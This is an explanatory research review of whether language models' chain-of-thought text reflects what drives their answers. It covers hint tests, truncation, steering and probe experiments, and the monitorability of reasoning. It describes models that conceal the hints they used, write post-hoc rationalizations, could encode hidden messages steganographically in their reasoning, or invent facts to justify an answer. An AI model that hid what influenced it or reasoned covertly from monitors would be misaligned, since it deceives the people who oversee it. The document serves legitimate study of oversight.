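# Causal relevance, completeness and explanatory faithfulness in the reasoning text of language models

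## Reasoning text and the three questions asked of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Before answering a question or acting on a task, many current models write a passage in which they restate the problem, try an approach or check a figure. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought (CoT) or a reasoning trace; "reasoning text" is a plainer name for it. Developers have models write it because it improves performance on mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps. Safety researchers, auditors and ordinary users read it because it looks like an account of why the model did what it did. Whether it is one depends on what an account is supposed to do, and people have wanted at least three things from it.

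### Prompt, reasoning text and answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short units of text: a common word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark. Starting from a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the same computation on the longer sequence. Reasoning text and answer both come out of this loop. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning text and A for the answer, the probability of a whole reply is

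p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C).

The model samples the reasoning text C given the prompt P, and then the answer A given both P and C. P appears in both factors because the model can still use the prompt when it writes the answer.

C is often by far the longest part. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the prompt takes 75 tokens and the model's output takes 1,186, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the visible reply. Some problems take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor to carry out a task, A may be an action instead of a sentence. The sequence also repeats, as the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again.

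Few users of commercial models ever see C. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* states that customers never get the raw chain of thought from its Claude models. A different model writes a summary, which the reasoning model does not receive, and many Claude models return no reasoning at all unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries". Raw text is easier to get from models that a developer has released for others to run. OpenAI released gpt-oss this way, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks software makers to return the raw text by default.

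Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer can have access to in four tiers: the computation inside the network, the raw text, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation for the end user. They warn that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction in the raw text, and can add coherence or claims that the raw text does not support. A Claude model never receives the summary of its reasoning, so the summary cannot have influenced the answer it accompanies, however well it describes the raw text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a third party cannot reproduce a developer's scores for its reasoning text without the raw traces. "Reasoning text" therefore means the raw text here, unless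 the word "summary" appears.

### A loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a language-model agent to decide on small loans. The prompt contains the bank's instructions and an application form with two facts about the applicant, an income of £30,000 a year and a postcode. The agent first writes its reasoning, which is that the income is low for a loan of this size, the repayments would take too large a share of it, and the bank should refuse. It then issues the refusal.

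An engineer at the bank wants to know whether the reasoning text affected the agent's decision. She could stop the agent just before it decides, replace the sentence about repayments with its opposite, leave the form unchanged and let the agent finish. Deliberately changing one part of a process to see what else changes is called an intervention. If the agent would now approve the loan, its reasoning text has *causal relevance*, meaning that changing the text, with all else held fixed, would change the answer.

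The reasoning text mentions only income, but a regulator worries that the postcode also influenced the decision, since postcodes can stand in for the wealth or ethnic make-up of a neighborhood. The regulator wants to know whether the text has *completeness*, meaning that it leaves out no important influence on the decision.

Finally, a loan officer has the next form on her desk, with the same postcode but an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual input, a version of the first form altered in some respect. She asks whether she can predict from the text she has just read what the agent will do now. The text has *explanatory faithfulness* if it would let an observer predict the agent's behavior on related inputs better than she could without it. The definition includes this comparison because the officer could make some prediction without the text, since she already knows the first form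 and the refusal, and most people would guess that a higher income helps.

All three questions are about the same few sentences, and answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

### How "faithfulness" came to name all three

Researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for each of these properties. Much of the present usage goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They traced the term to a 1985 work and distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They had in mind heat maps over input words, sets of decision rules, and text from a separate component trained on human explanations. Such a component learns to produce explanations that sound right, but its training doesn't tie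 them to the decisions they explain. Their subject did not include reasoning text that a model writes on its way to an answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an example from the courts. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In this setting, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

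This definition is hard to apply because nobody can directly compare an explanation with a model's "true reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what such a process is and how one would compare two of them. They found several tests in the literature, each for some consequence that a faithful explanation ought to have, but nothing guarantees that the tests agree. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision, which is close to the loan officer's question. In erasure, the experimenter deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the least important parts and expects it to stay the same. If deleting the least important parts changes the decision, this suggests that the explanation missed an influence, which is roughly the regulator's concern.

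Later work on reasoning text also defines faithfulness in different ways. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) sort earlier tests of faithfulness by what they examine: whether the answer depends on the text, whether the text discloses influential features of the prompt, and whether single steps matter or fit together. They add their own definition, under which a text is faithful when the earlier steps the model relies on are the ones that logically support what comes next. Li and colleagues stay closer to the 2020 wording, calling a step faithful when the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps to cause the output.

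*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studies training methods that shorten reasoning text. It uses "faithfulness" to mean whether the text predicts the model's answers on related inputs, and "monitorability" to mean whether the text reveals that something influenced the answer. After such training, faithfulness mostly fell, but the models acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before. A reader who takes "faithfulness" to mean disclosure, as many papers do, would think these two findings contradict each other.

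### Four requirements

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the fullest attempt to specify what makes a chain of thought faithful. They call an explanation faithful when it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified model that keeps the causes that matter and gets the relations between them right. The November 2026 version divides this definition into four requirements.

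Causal relevance concerns the individual steps: an assertion in the reasoning is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning rather than on some other basis that the reasoning disguises. Completeness requires the text to include all the critical causes of the conclusion. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the relevant standards of correctness, such as the rules of logic or the constraints of law.

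Barez and colleagues illustrate a failure of causal dependence with a problem about the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt contains a false hint that these add up to 32. A model may copy the false sum into its last step, answer 32, and never mention the hint. (Experiments that plant a cue in this way are called hint tests.) The example does not fit the definition cleanly, because the false sum in the last step may well have led the model to its answer. The text plainly omits where the sum came from, but that is a failure of completeness. The July 2025 version of the paper did not list causal dependence separately, and it is still hard to distinguish from the related concepts.

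Barez and colleagues are also inconsistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly and a faithful text would then show bad reasoning, but a few lines later they call all four requirements jointly necessary. The first statement is better. If the loan agent refuses because it miscalculated a percentage, a text that shows the miscalculation is an accurate account of the refusal.

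The paper is more lenient about completeness than its title might suggest. A chain of thought "need not verbalise every internal computation to be faithful", since a network performs an enormous number of arithmetic operations for each token and no readable text could list them. It must still mention the causes that mattered, such as the postcode. This requirement is not open to the charge, sometimes made against critics of reasoning text, of demanding an impossible transcript. Jacovi and Goldberg made a related concession in 2020, when they called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argued for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing.

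### How many papers rely on it

Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers treat reasoning text as an account of what the model computed. They collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv preprints, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that had at least eight pages and used "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels. Papers in the lowest level make no claim about interpretability. Papers in the next two use interpretability language as framing or show the reasoning to readers as an explanation. Papers in the top two have a method or a safety case that would fail if the reasoning text did not reflect the model's computation.

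The top two levels contained 18.6% and 3.1% of the papers, or 21.7% in all. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), though these groups are small. The 2025 version of the paper gave an overall figure of 244 papers, or about a quarter.

The 21.7% figure is imprecise. GPT-4o read at most 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, chosen around words like "interpretability" and "transparency". A person who classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels came within one level of them in 80% of cases. That is a lenient standard, because a difference of one level can determine whether a paper counts toward the 21.7%. In ten of the 100, GPT-4o chose one of the top two levels and the person did not. If the sample resembled the whole, GPT-4o gave those labels to about 22 of the 100, so the person rejected nearly half of them. Barez and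 colleagues do not report how many errors went the other way. The evidence still supports the claim that a sizable minority of this literature, perhaps a tenth to a fifth, builds on the assumption that reasoning text reflects the computation behind the answer.

### Terms

That assumption differs from property to property, so the properties need separate names. Causal relevance, as defined for the engineer, can apply to a single step or to the whole text, and it covers most of what Barez and colleagues divide between relevance and dependence. Soundness is not one of the properties used here.

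Completeness has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Disclosure* means that the reasoning text states that a given factor influenced the answer. A loan agent that writes down the applicant's postcode has not disclosed its influence unless it also writes that the postcode affected the decision. *Screening off* is a statistical relation in which, once the reasoning text C is known, the prompt P gives no further information about the answer A, so p(A | P, C) = p(A | C). An observer who had the loan agent's reasoning could then predict the decision just as well without the application form.

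According to Barez and colleagues, if a model's reasoning is complete, one can rely on it to predict the model's behavior. This report treats explanatory faithfulness as a separate property, because whether complete reasoning is also explanatorily faithful has to be argued and tested.

*Monitorability* means that a given monitor, human or automated, can detect a specified behavior or influence from the reasoning text. It differs from the other properties because it depends on who is reading. The same text may be enough for an experienced loan officer but useless to a simple automated filter.

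## Why generating an answer from earlier text does not prove that the text guides it

Given how a language model generates text, it is tempting to conclude that its reasoning must guide its answer. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The model computes the answer A from the prompt P and the reasoning text C.
2. So C is among the causes of A.
3. So the reasoning written in C guides the model to A.

Any model that writes one token at a time from everything before it generates its answer from its earlier reasoning text, which this report calls self-conditioning. This does not prove that the text affects the answer, because a computation can take in a value that makes no difference to the result. Even if the text does affect the answer, it might do so by some route other than the meaning of its sentences.

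### An input that makes no difference

The formula for the probability of a whole reply, p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C), cannot show what influences what, although it can look like a mathematical statement of step 2. It is a general rule of probability that holds for any two events. The probability of A given C is defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of C, and multiplying through by the probability of C gives the formula. The rule also holds in the other order, p(C, A | P) = p(A | P) × p(C | P, A), even though the model writes its answer last.

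Suppose the loan agent now receives a strong application. It writes an argument for approval 90% of the time and an argument against 10% of the time, and it approves with probability 0.97 after either one. The probability of an argument for approval followed by approval is 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873. The probability of an argument against followed by approval is 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.097. Both figures follow from the formula, and they add up to 0.97, the overall probability of approval. C is part of the input when the agent decides, but approval is equally likely whichever argument C contains.

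Step 2 requires p(A | P, C) to differ between one text C and another while P stays the same. Such a difference is good evidence of causal relevance, because the network computes only from P and C and so responds to a given text in the same way whether it wrote the text or an experimenter pasted it in. But whether the probability differs depends on the model and the kind of prompt, so researchers have to test for it in each case.

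Reading the bank's records would not be enough. Suppose the agent also receives weak applications, writes an argument against 90% of them, and approves 3% of them regardless of what it has written. With 1,000 applications of each kind, the records would look like this:

| Application | Arguments for approval | Approved after these | Arguments against | Approved after these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
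| Strong | 900 | 873 | 100 | 97 |
| Weak | 100 | 3 | 900 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 876 | 1,000 | 124 |

The agent approves 87.6% of applications after arguing for approval and 12.4% after arguing against it. Within each row, though, the approval rate is the same after either argument. The argument predicts the decision because both depend on the application. An auditor who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the arguments drive the decisions.

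### Influence through the surface of the text

Now imagine a model that answers multiple-choice questions by a single rule, which is to output the last option letter in its reasoning text. If an experimenter changes the final "B" to "C", the answer changes from B to C, so the text has causal relevance. If she replaces every sentence of the argument with its negation and leaves the letter alone, the answer stays the same. The text controls the answer completely, but the argument plays no part once the letter is there. (The argument may have led the model to write that letter in the first place. In that case the question is what produced the letter.)

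Some small models rely more on the stated answer than on the working when they read a finished solution. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used school arithmetic problems with worked solutions ending in a line of the form "The answer is X". He combined correct or corrupted working with a correct or wrong last line and asked each model for its answer. Qwen 2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, was right 95% of the time when only the working was corrupted and 40% of the time when only the last line was wrong. The figures for the larger Qwen3-8B were 98.7% and 35.3%. The working still had some effect, since Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy with a wrong last line fell from 40% to 2% when the working was corrupted too.

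Larger models copied the wrong line less often. Two models with about 7 billion parameters followed it in 98% and 100% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Qwen answered correctly 94% of the time despite the wrong line but could solve only 30% of the problems from the question alone, so it must have used the working. The models' sizes may not fully explain the difference in copying, because the 7-billion-parameter models received a more forceful wrong ending than the two larger ones. The models were also reading solutions that somebody else had written. When models wrote their own, Garcia found that they had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The copying result therefore describes how a model reads a completed text, and it does not show that the working had no effect while the model wrote it.

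### Text and answer as two reports of one decision

In the table of loan applications, something about the application settled the decision and also shaped the text. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, built an argument on this possibility. According to the post, research on faithfulness had mostly tested whether behavior fits a simple causal diagram:

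question → reasoning text → answer

If the diagram is right, the answer depends only on the text, meaning that the text screens off the prompt. According to the post, this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

It is not necessary because the true diagram might be

reasoning text ← actual reasoning → answer

with one earlier process as the common cause of both. nostalgebraist expects this for easy questions, which a model can answer in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network to produce one token. The text may then be an accurate transcript of how the model got there, even though the answer does not depend on it. The loan agent's texts could be like this. After an argument against approval, the agent approves 97% of strong applications and 3% of weak ones, so the prompt still matters once the text is known and screening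 off fails. Yet when the agent writes that an applicant's income is too low and then refuses, low income may really be why.

The same diagram also fits a worse case, in which the postcode determined the refusal and the agent then wrote about income. The text would be a post-hoc rationalization, an argument for an answer that something else had already determined. An observer who knows only that the text and the answer have a common cause cannot tell which of these cases she is seeing.

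Screening off is also not sufficient, because the answer could depend on the text in a way that no reader would expect. Suppose the loan agent writes only about income, but it calls people from some postcodes "the applicant" and people from others "the customer", and it refuses whenever its text contains "the applicant". The decision depends only on the text, so screening off holds, but the argument about income does not affect the decision. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. An engineer who reversed the sentence about repayments would see no effect, and she would have little reason to try changing "applicant" to "customer".

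*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists ways in which reasoning text can mislead, and Max Nadeau adapted that list into three kinds of unfaithful text. In *epiphenomenal* reasoning, writing the text does not help the model produce its answer, as when the text merely reports or rationalizes a decision. In *hidden parallel* reasoning, the extra forward passes help because the network does useful work during them, but the results do not appear in the text. In *encoded serial* reasoning, the text carries results from one stage of a calculation to the next in a form that humans cannot understand. Step 2 is false for epiphenomenal reasoning. In the other two kinds, writing the text does contribute to the answer, but step 3 fails.

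Lanham and colleagues found little sign that models benefit from the extra computation alone or from a code hidden in the wording. Accuracy was no higher than when answering directly if the reasoning was replaced with a row of periods, which gives the network extra passes but no content. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should disrupt a code based on wording or punctuation, left performance about the same. These results are averages from 2023 models, and the paraphrase test could miss a code that a model used only occasionally or one that the paraphrase happened to preserve.

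### Decoding the answer before the text begins

To find out whether a model decides on its answer before it writes, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the eventual answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, when the model has not yet written any reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. For each task, their probe was the difference between the model's average activations on questions it went on to answer "yes" and on those it went on to answer "no". They report the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at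 least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether social behavior is acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

Reasoning text improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so Cox and colleagues conclude that on that task the models work out the answer while writing. But in their results, the model that gained most from reasoning on the task, Gemma 2 9B (from 65.4% to 89.6%), also had the most predictable answers. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable. The explanation seems to account for differences between tasks better than differences between models.

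Predicting an answer also does not show that a decision has been made. A weather forecaster can predict that someone will take an umbrella before that person has thought about it. Cox and colleagues tested whether the activations had any influence by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. When a model had correctly answered "no", they added the probe's "yes" pattern, and vice versa. For comparison, they added unrelated patterns of equal size. These also flipped some answers, since a badly disrupted model ends up guessing, but the probe's pattern flipped more in every case.

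The steered texts went wrong in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The second pattern suggests that something other than the written argument produced the answer. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had little success steering the only model they tried that was trained specifically to reason at length.

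Reasoning text can affect a model's answer even when a probe can predict that answer almost perfectly in advance. On the anachronisms task, where answers were this predictable and the models did not need the text to reach them, substituting a misleading chain of reasoning flipped more than half of the answers in every model. When a steered model invents a false premise and answers in line with it, the model's early leaning may be affecting the answer through the text.

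Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on whether a model calls an external tool, such as a search function. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test requests. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The prediction at that point matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. This agreement is high, but with only two options much of it would occur by chance, and the reasoning could still have changed a substantial minority of decisions.

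The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of steering. Steering with a pattern taken from an unrelated task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered toward using a tool, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in the text. On one test set, they agreed about 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call, and in 53 of these they judged that the new text relied on invented facts, default values or user wishes.

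The same experiment provides some evidence that the text contributes to the decision. Steering flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its reasoning was switched off. On one test set, steering toward a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. If the text only reported a decision, writing it should not make the decision easier to change. The text may have led the model to the new action, with each invented fact making the next step more likely. Alternatively, steering may have acted on every token and had more chances to work in a longer reply. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

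Much larger models behave differently on easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to find the final answer in three ways: using a probe, cutting the model off and making it answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods were accurate from near the start, but the third became accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together.

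The measure is the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises minus the rate at which the outside reader's accuracy rises. A value near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the network settles on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a noticeable gap remained even on hard questions. Whether a given model settles on an answer before writing its justification can therefore depend on how hard the question is.

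These methods may also detect something weaker than a decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose activations already favored one answer while its written derivation arrived at a different value. The model then wrote that its solution matched none of the options. The paper cautions that, in mathematics, its measure may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. The model may therefore have favored an option without having worked out why it was right, even though it appears to have known the answer and written the derivation for show.

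### What long calculations require

The best reply to this argument starts from a limit on how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single forward pass. The model has a fixed number of layers, and each works on the output of the one before, so one pass can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Suppose a problem applies 500 operations to a number, each depending on the previous result. If the model has too few layers to perform them all and there is no shortcut, it cannot finish in one pass.

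Writing out reasoning helps a model because each token produced at the last layer is fed back in at the first, so the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. Extra length without informative tokens doesn't provide this benefit. Later positions can use what earlier positions computed, but only at higher layers, so no chain of steps can be longer than the number of layers. nostalgebraist describes the written tokens as a bottleneck through which everything must pass from one sequential step to the next. nostalgebraist also notes that special training can teach a model to benefit from a string of dots, but only as it would from a wider single pass. The argument would not apply to a model that could carry its internal state forward without turning it into tokens.

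Therefore, when a model reliably solves a problem too long for one pass, and has not memorized the solution, the text must have contributed to the solution. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) tests a version of this claim. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics questions that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. It added clues to the answers, some of which stated the answer, while others required arithmetic or solving a small puzzle. METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything, and counted a clue as requiring reasoning text if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

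In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it, and those three may have been labeling errors. When these models needed to write in order to solve the clue, they almost always wrote the steps in readable form. However, they did not reliably say that they were using a clue. A model can write out all the arithmetic and still misreport where the numbers came from, as in METR's invented example of a model that attributes the sum to a dream.

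The result has limits. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used prompts that pushed them to use the clues, and it kept only clues that the models could reliably solve when they wrote out their reasoning. Prompts that encouraged the models to obscure their reasoning made little difference, though METR calls the pressure from these prompts modest.

The serial-computation argument therefore establishes step 2 for one class of tasks. In those tasks, some information had to pass through the written tokens, and sufficiently different tokens would have led to a different answer. The argument does not establish step 3, because the tokens might carry intermediate results in a code, like the loan agent's choice between "applicant" and "customer". METR accepts that nothing guarantees the reasoning will be intelligible. Its runs are evidence that these models used plain language for these clues,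 but nothing in how the models generate text required them to.

The argument also applies only to the parts of a task that are too long for the model to do in one pass. METR suggests that many dangerous behaviors, such as planning sabotage, are complex enough for a model to benefit from writing them out. That seems plausible for a plan with many stages, but less so for a simple bias. Working out a repayment schedule for an applicant earning £30,000 may take many dependent steps that the loan agent can't do without writing. But a postcode can bias the decision without a long calculation, so the same text could be necessary for the repayment figure and have no effect on the refusal.

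## Testing whether reasoning text changes the answer

Reasoning text is causally relevant if changing it while keeping the prompt fixed would change the answer. This definition doesn't specify which change to make. An experimenter can delete the text, cut it short, reword it, insert a mistake, or replace it with text the model wrote for a different prompt. The answer may change under some of these interventions but not others.

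### How much of an influence passes through the text

Suppose an experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. The hint can affect the model's answer directly, and it can also change the reasoning text, which then changes the answer. The experimenter can separate these effects by swapping the reasoning texts between the prompts with and without the hint.

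Write P₀ for the prompt without the hint and P₁ for the prompt with it. Let q(i, j) be the probability that the model chooses B when it has prompt Pᵢ and a reasoning text that it originally wrote for prompt Pⱼ:

q(i, j) = Σ p(C | Pⱼ) × p(B | Pᵢ, C), summed over all texts C.

The effects of the hint are then differences between these probabilities:

total effect = q(1, 1) − q(0, 0)

direct effect = q(1, 0) − q(0, 0)

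text-mediated effect = q(0, 1) − q(0, 0)

In an invented case, the model chooses B at these rates:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 20% | 70% |
| Prompt with the hint | 30% | 80% |

The total effect is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning text written without it raises the rate by 30 − 20 = 10 points, which is the direct effect. Omitting the hint but using the reasoning text written with it raises the rate by 70 − 20 = 50 points. The hint therefore affects the answer mostly through the reasoning text.

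The direct and text-mediated effects add up to the total here, but they don't always. For example, the hinted text might argue that the professor's choice is the safest, which may persuade the model only if the prompt mentions a professor. If the 70% in the table were 25%, the text-mediated effect would be 5 points under the unhinted prompt but still 80 − 30 = 50 points under the hinted one. The effect is worth measuring under both prompts.

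A nonzero text-mediated effect shows that the reasoning text is causally relevant, because two sets of texts led to different answers under the same prompt. The text can still be relevant when the effect is zero. For example, changing the postcode might not change the loan agent's argument about income, so the postcode would have no effect through the text, even though reversing that argument would turn the refusal into an approval.

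Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this kind of analysis to real hints. They studied cases in which three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They found that the text could still carry part of the hint's influence. This can happen if a hint toward B leads the model to write an argument for B that doesn't mention the hint. In a separate test on such cases, they replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one.

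### Truncation, inserted mistakes and paraphrase

Many later tests are based on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, the 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 reasoning texts for each question. The texts averaged four sentences.

In the truncation test, researchers cut each reasoning text after every sentence in turn, starting with no text at all, and asked the model for a final answer each time. The score is roughly how often these answers differed from the one the model gave after the full text, averaged over the cuts. A score of 0 means the model gave the same answer however early they cut the text.

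In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The tested model then continued the text from that point and answered. Lanham and colleagues scored the result in the same way, and half of their tasks show the range:

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
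| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests, because reasoning text can correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. In the LogiQA row, reasoning raised accuracy by only a point, yet cutting or corrupting the text changed many answers.

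If the answer stays the same after an early cut, the model did not need the rest of the text, though the rest may still have had an effect when it was there. Someone who can add 47 and 38 in her head may still read the sum off the page if it is written there. The mistake test helps detect this kind of reliance, because a wrong sum will mislead someone who relies on the page. On every task in the table, the mistake score is higher than the truncation score.

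In the paraphrase test for hidden codes, mentioned earlier, a model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of each text, and the tested model wrote the rest. Lanham and colleagues did not have the end reworded because it usually states the answer, which the tested model could then have copied. Accuracy did not change, but this result means little by itself, because rewording makes no difference whether the model uses the meaning of the text or ignores the text. On AQuA, mistakes in the text did change the answer, so the two results together suggest that the content mattered.

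Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models of the same size relied less on the reasoning text when the sums were easier. How much the text affects the answer seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

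In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 16 models to think step by step, then split each reply into sentences. They deleted one sentence, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". Necessity was 1.7% for Claude Opus on 486 medical questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was 24% on the medical questions and between 74% and 88% on the other five tasks.

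They describe texts with very low necessity as decorative, but their test can give a low figure for a text that controls the answer. In their own medical example, the last of eleven steps names the diagnosis and the answer, B. As they describe the procedure, deleting an observation from step 3 would leave that last step in place. Garcia found that some models copy a stated answer even when it conflicts with the working, so the model could still answer B because it copies B from the last step.

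Redundant steps also hide each other's effects. Suppose the loan agent writes that the repayments would take too large a share of the income and that the income is below the bank's minimum, and suppose it treats either point as enough for a refusal. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the decision, but deleting both turns the refusal into an approval. A test that deletes one sentence at a time would therefore give the text a necessity of zero, even though the text determines the decision.

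Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a calculation. They argue that if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% when it judged whether short reviews were positive. They conclude that redundancy would require an absurd number of lines of reasoning, at least 1,000. But their inequality gives k ≤ 1,000, which is an upper limit that they misread as a lower one. As the loan example shows, two complete lines of reasoning are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

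One of their results may be a case of redundancy. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of school arithmetic problems when it reasoned in writing and 2% when it had to answer at once, yet deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers. The text as a whole apparently mattered, although hardly any single sentence did. The 2% figure is doubtful, though, because Kimi probably failed to produce usable answers when it was tested without reasoning in a follow-up on the review task. It scored 0% there, where guessing would have given about 50%.

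The high figures for o4-mini also need careful interpretation. Since OpenAI withholds o4-mini's raw reasoning text, the deleted sentences must have come from its visible replies. The model could reason again in hidden text before each new answer.

Deleting groups of sentences would reveal redundancy, but it would require many more tests. A text of six sentences allows six single deletions and 63 deletions of one or more sentences.

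### Errors in easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They avoided asking for the answer in a new request, which might prompt the model to start over. In school arithmetic problems, they altered a number or an operation. In other subjects, they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

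A language model then sorted the continuations by whether the tested model ignored the error, corrected it, or carried it into a wrong answer. The main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test set | Accuracy before any edit | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
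| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

A model's answer may stay the same after an error is inserted into its reasoning because the model ignored the error or because it corrected it. If the model writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the edited step has affected the text that follows, though not the final answer. These cases are difficult to separate. When Jia and Mu varied the classifier's instructions, the share of correct continuations that it counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. The number of errors carried into the answer did not depend on the instructions.

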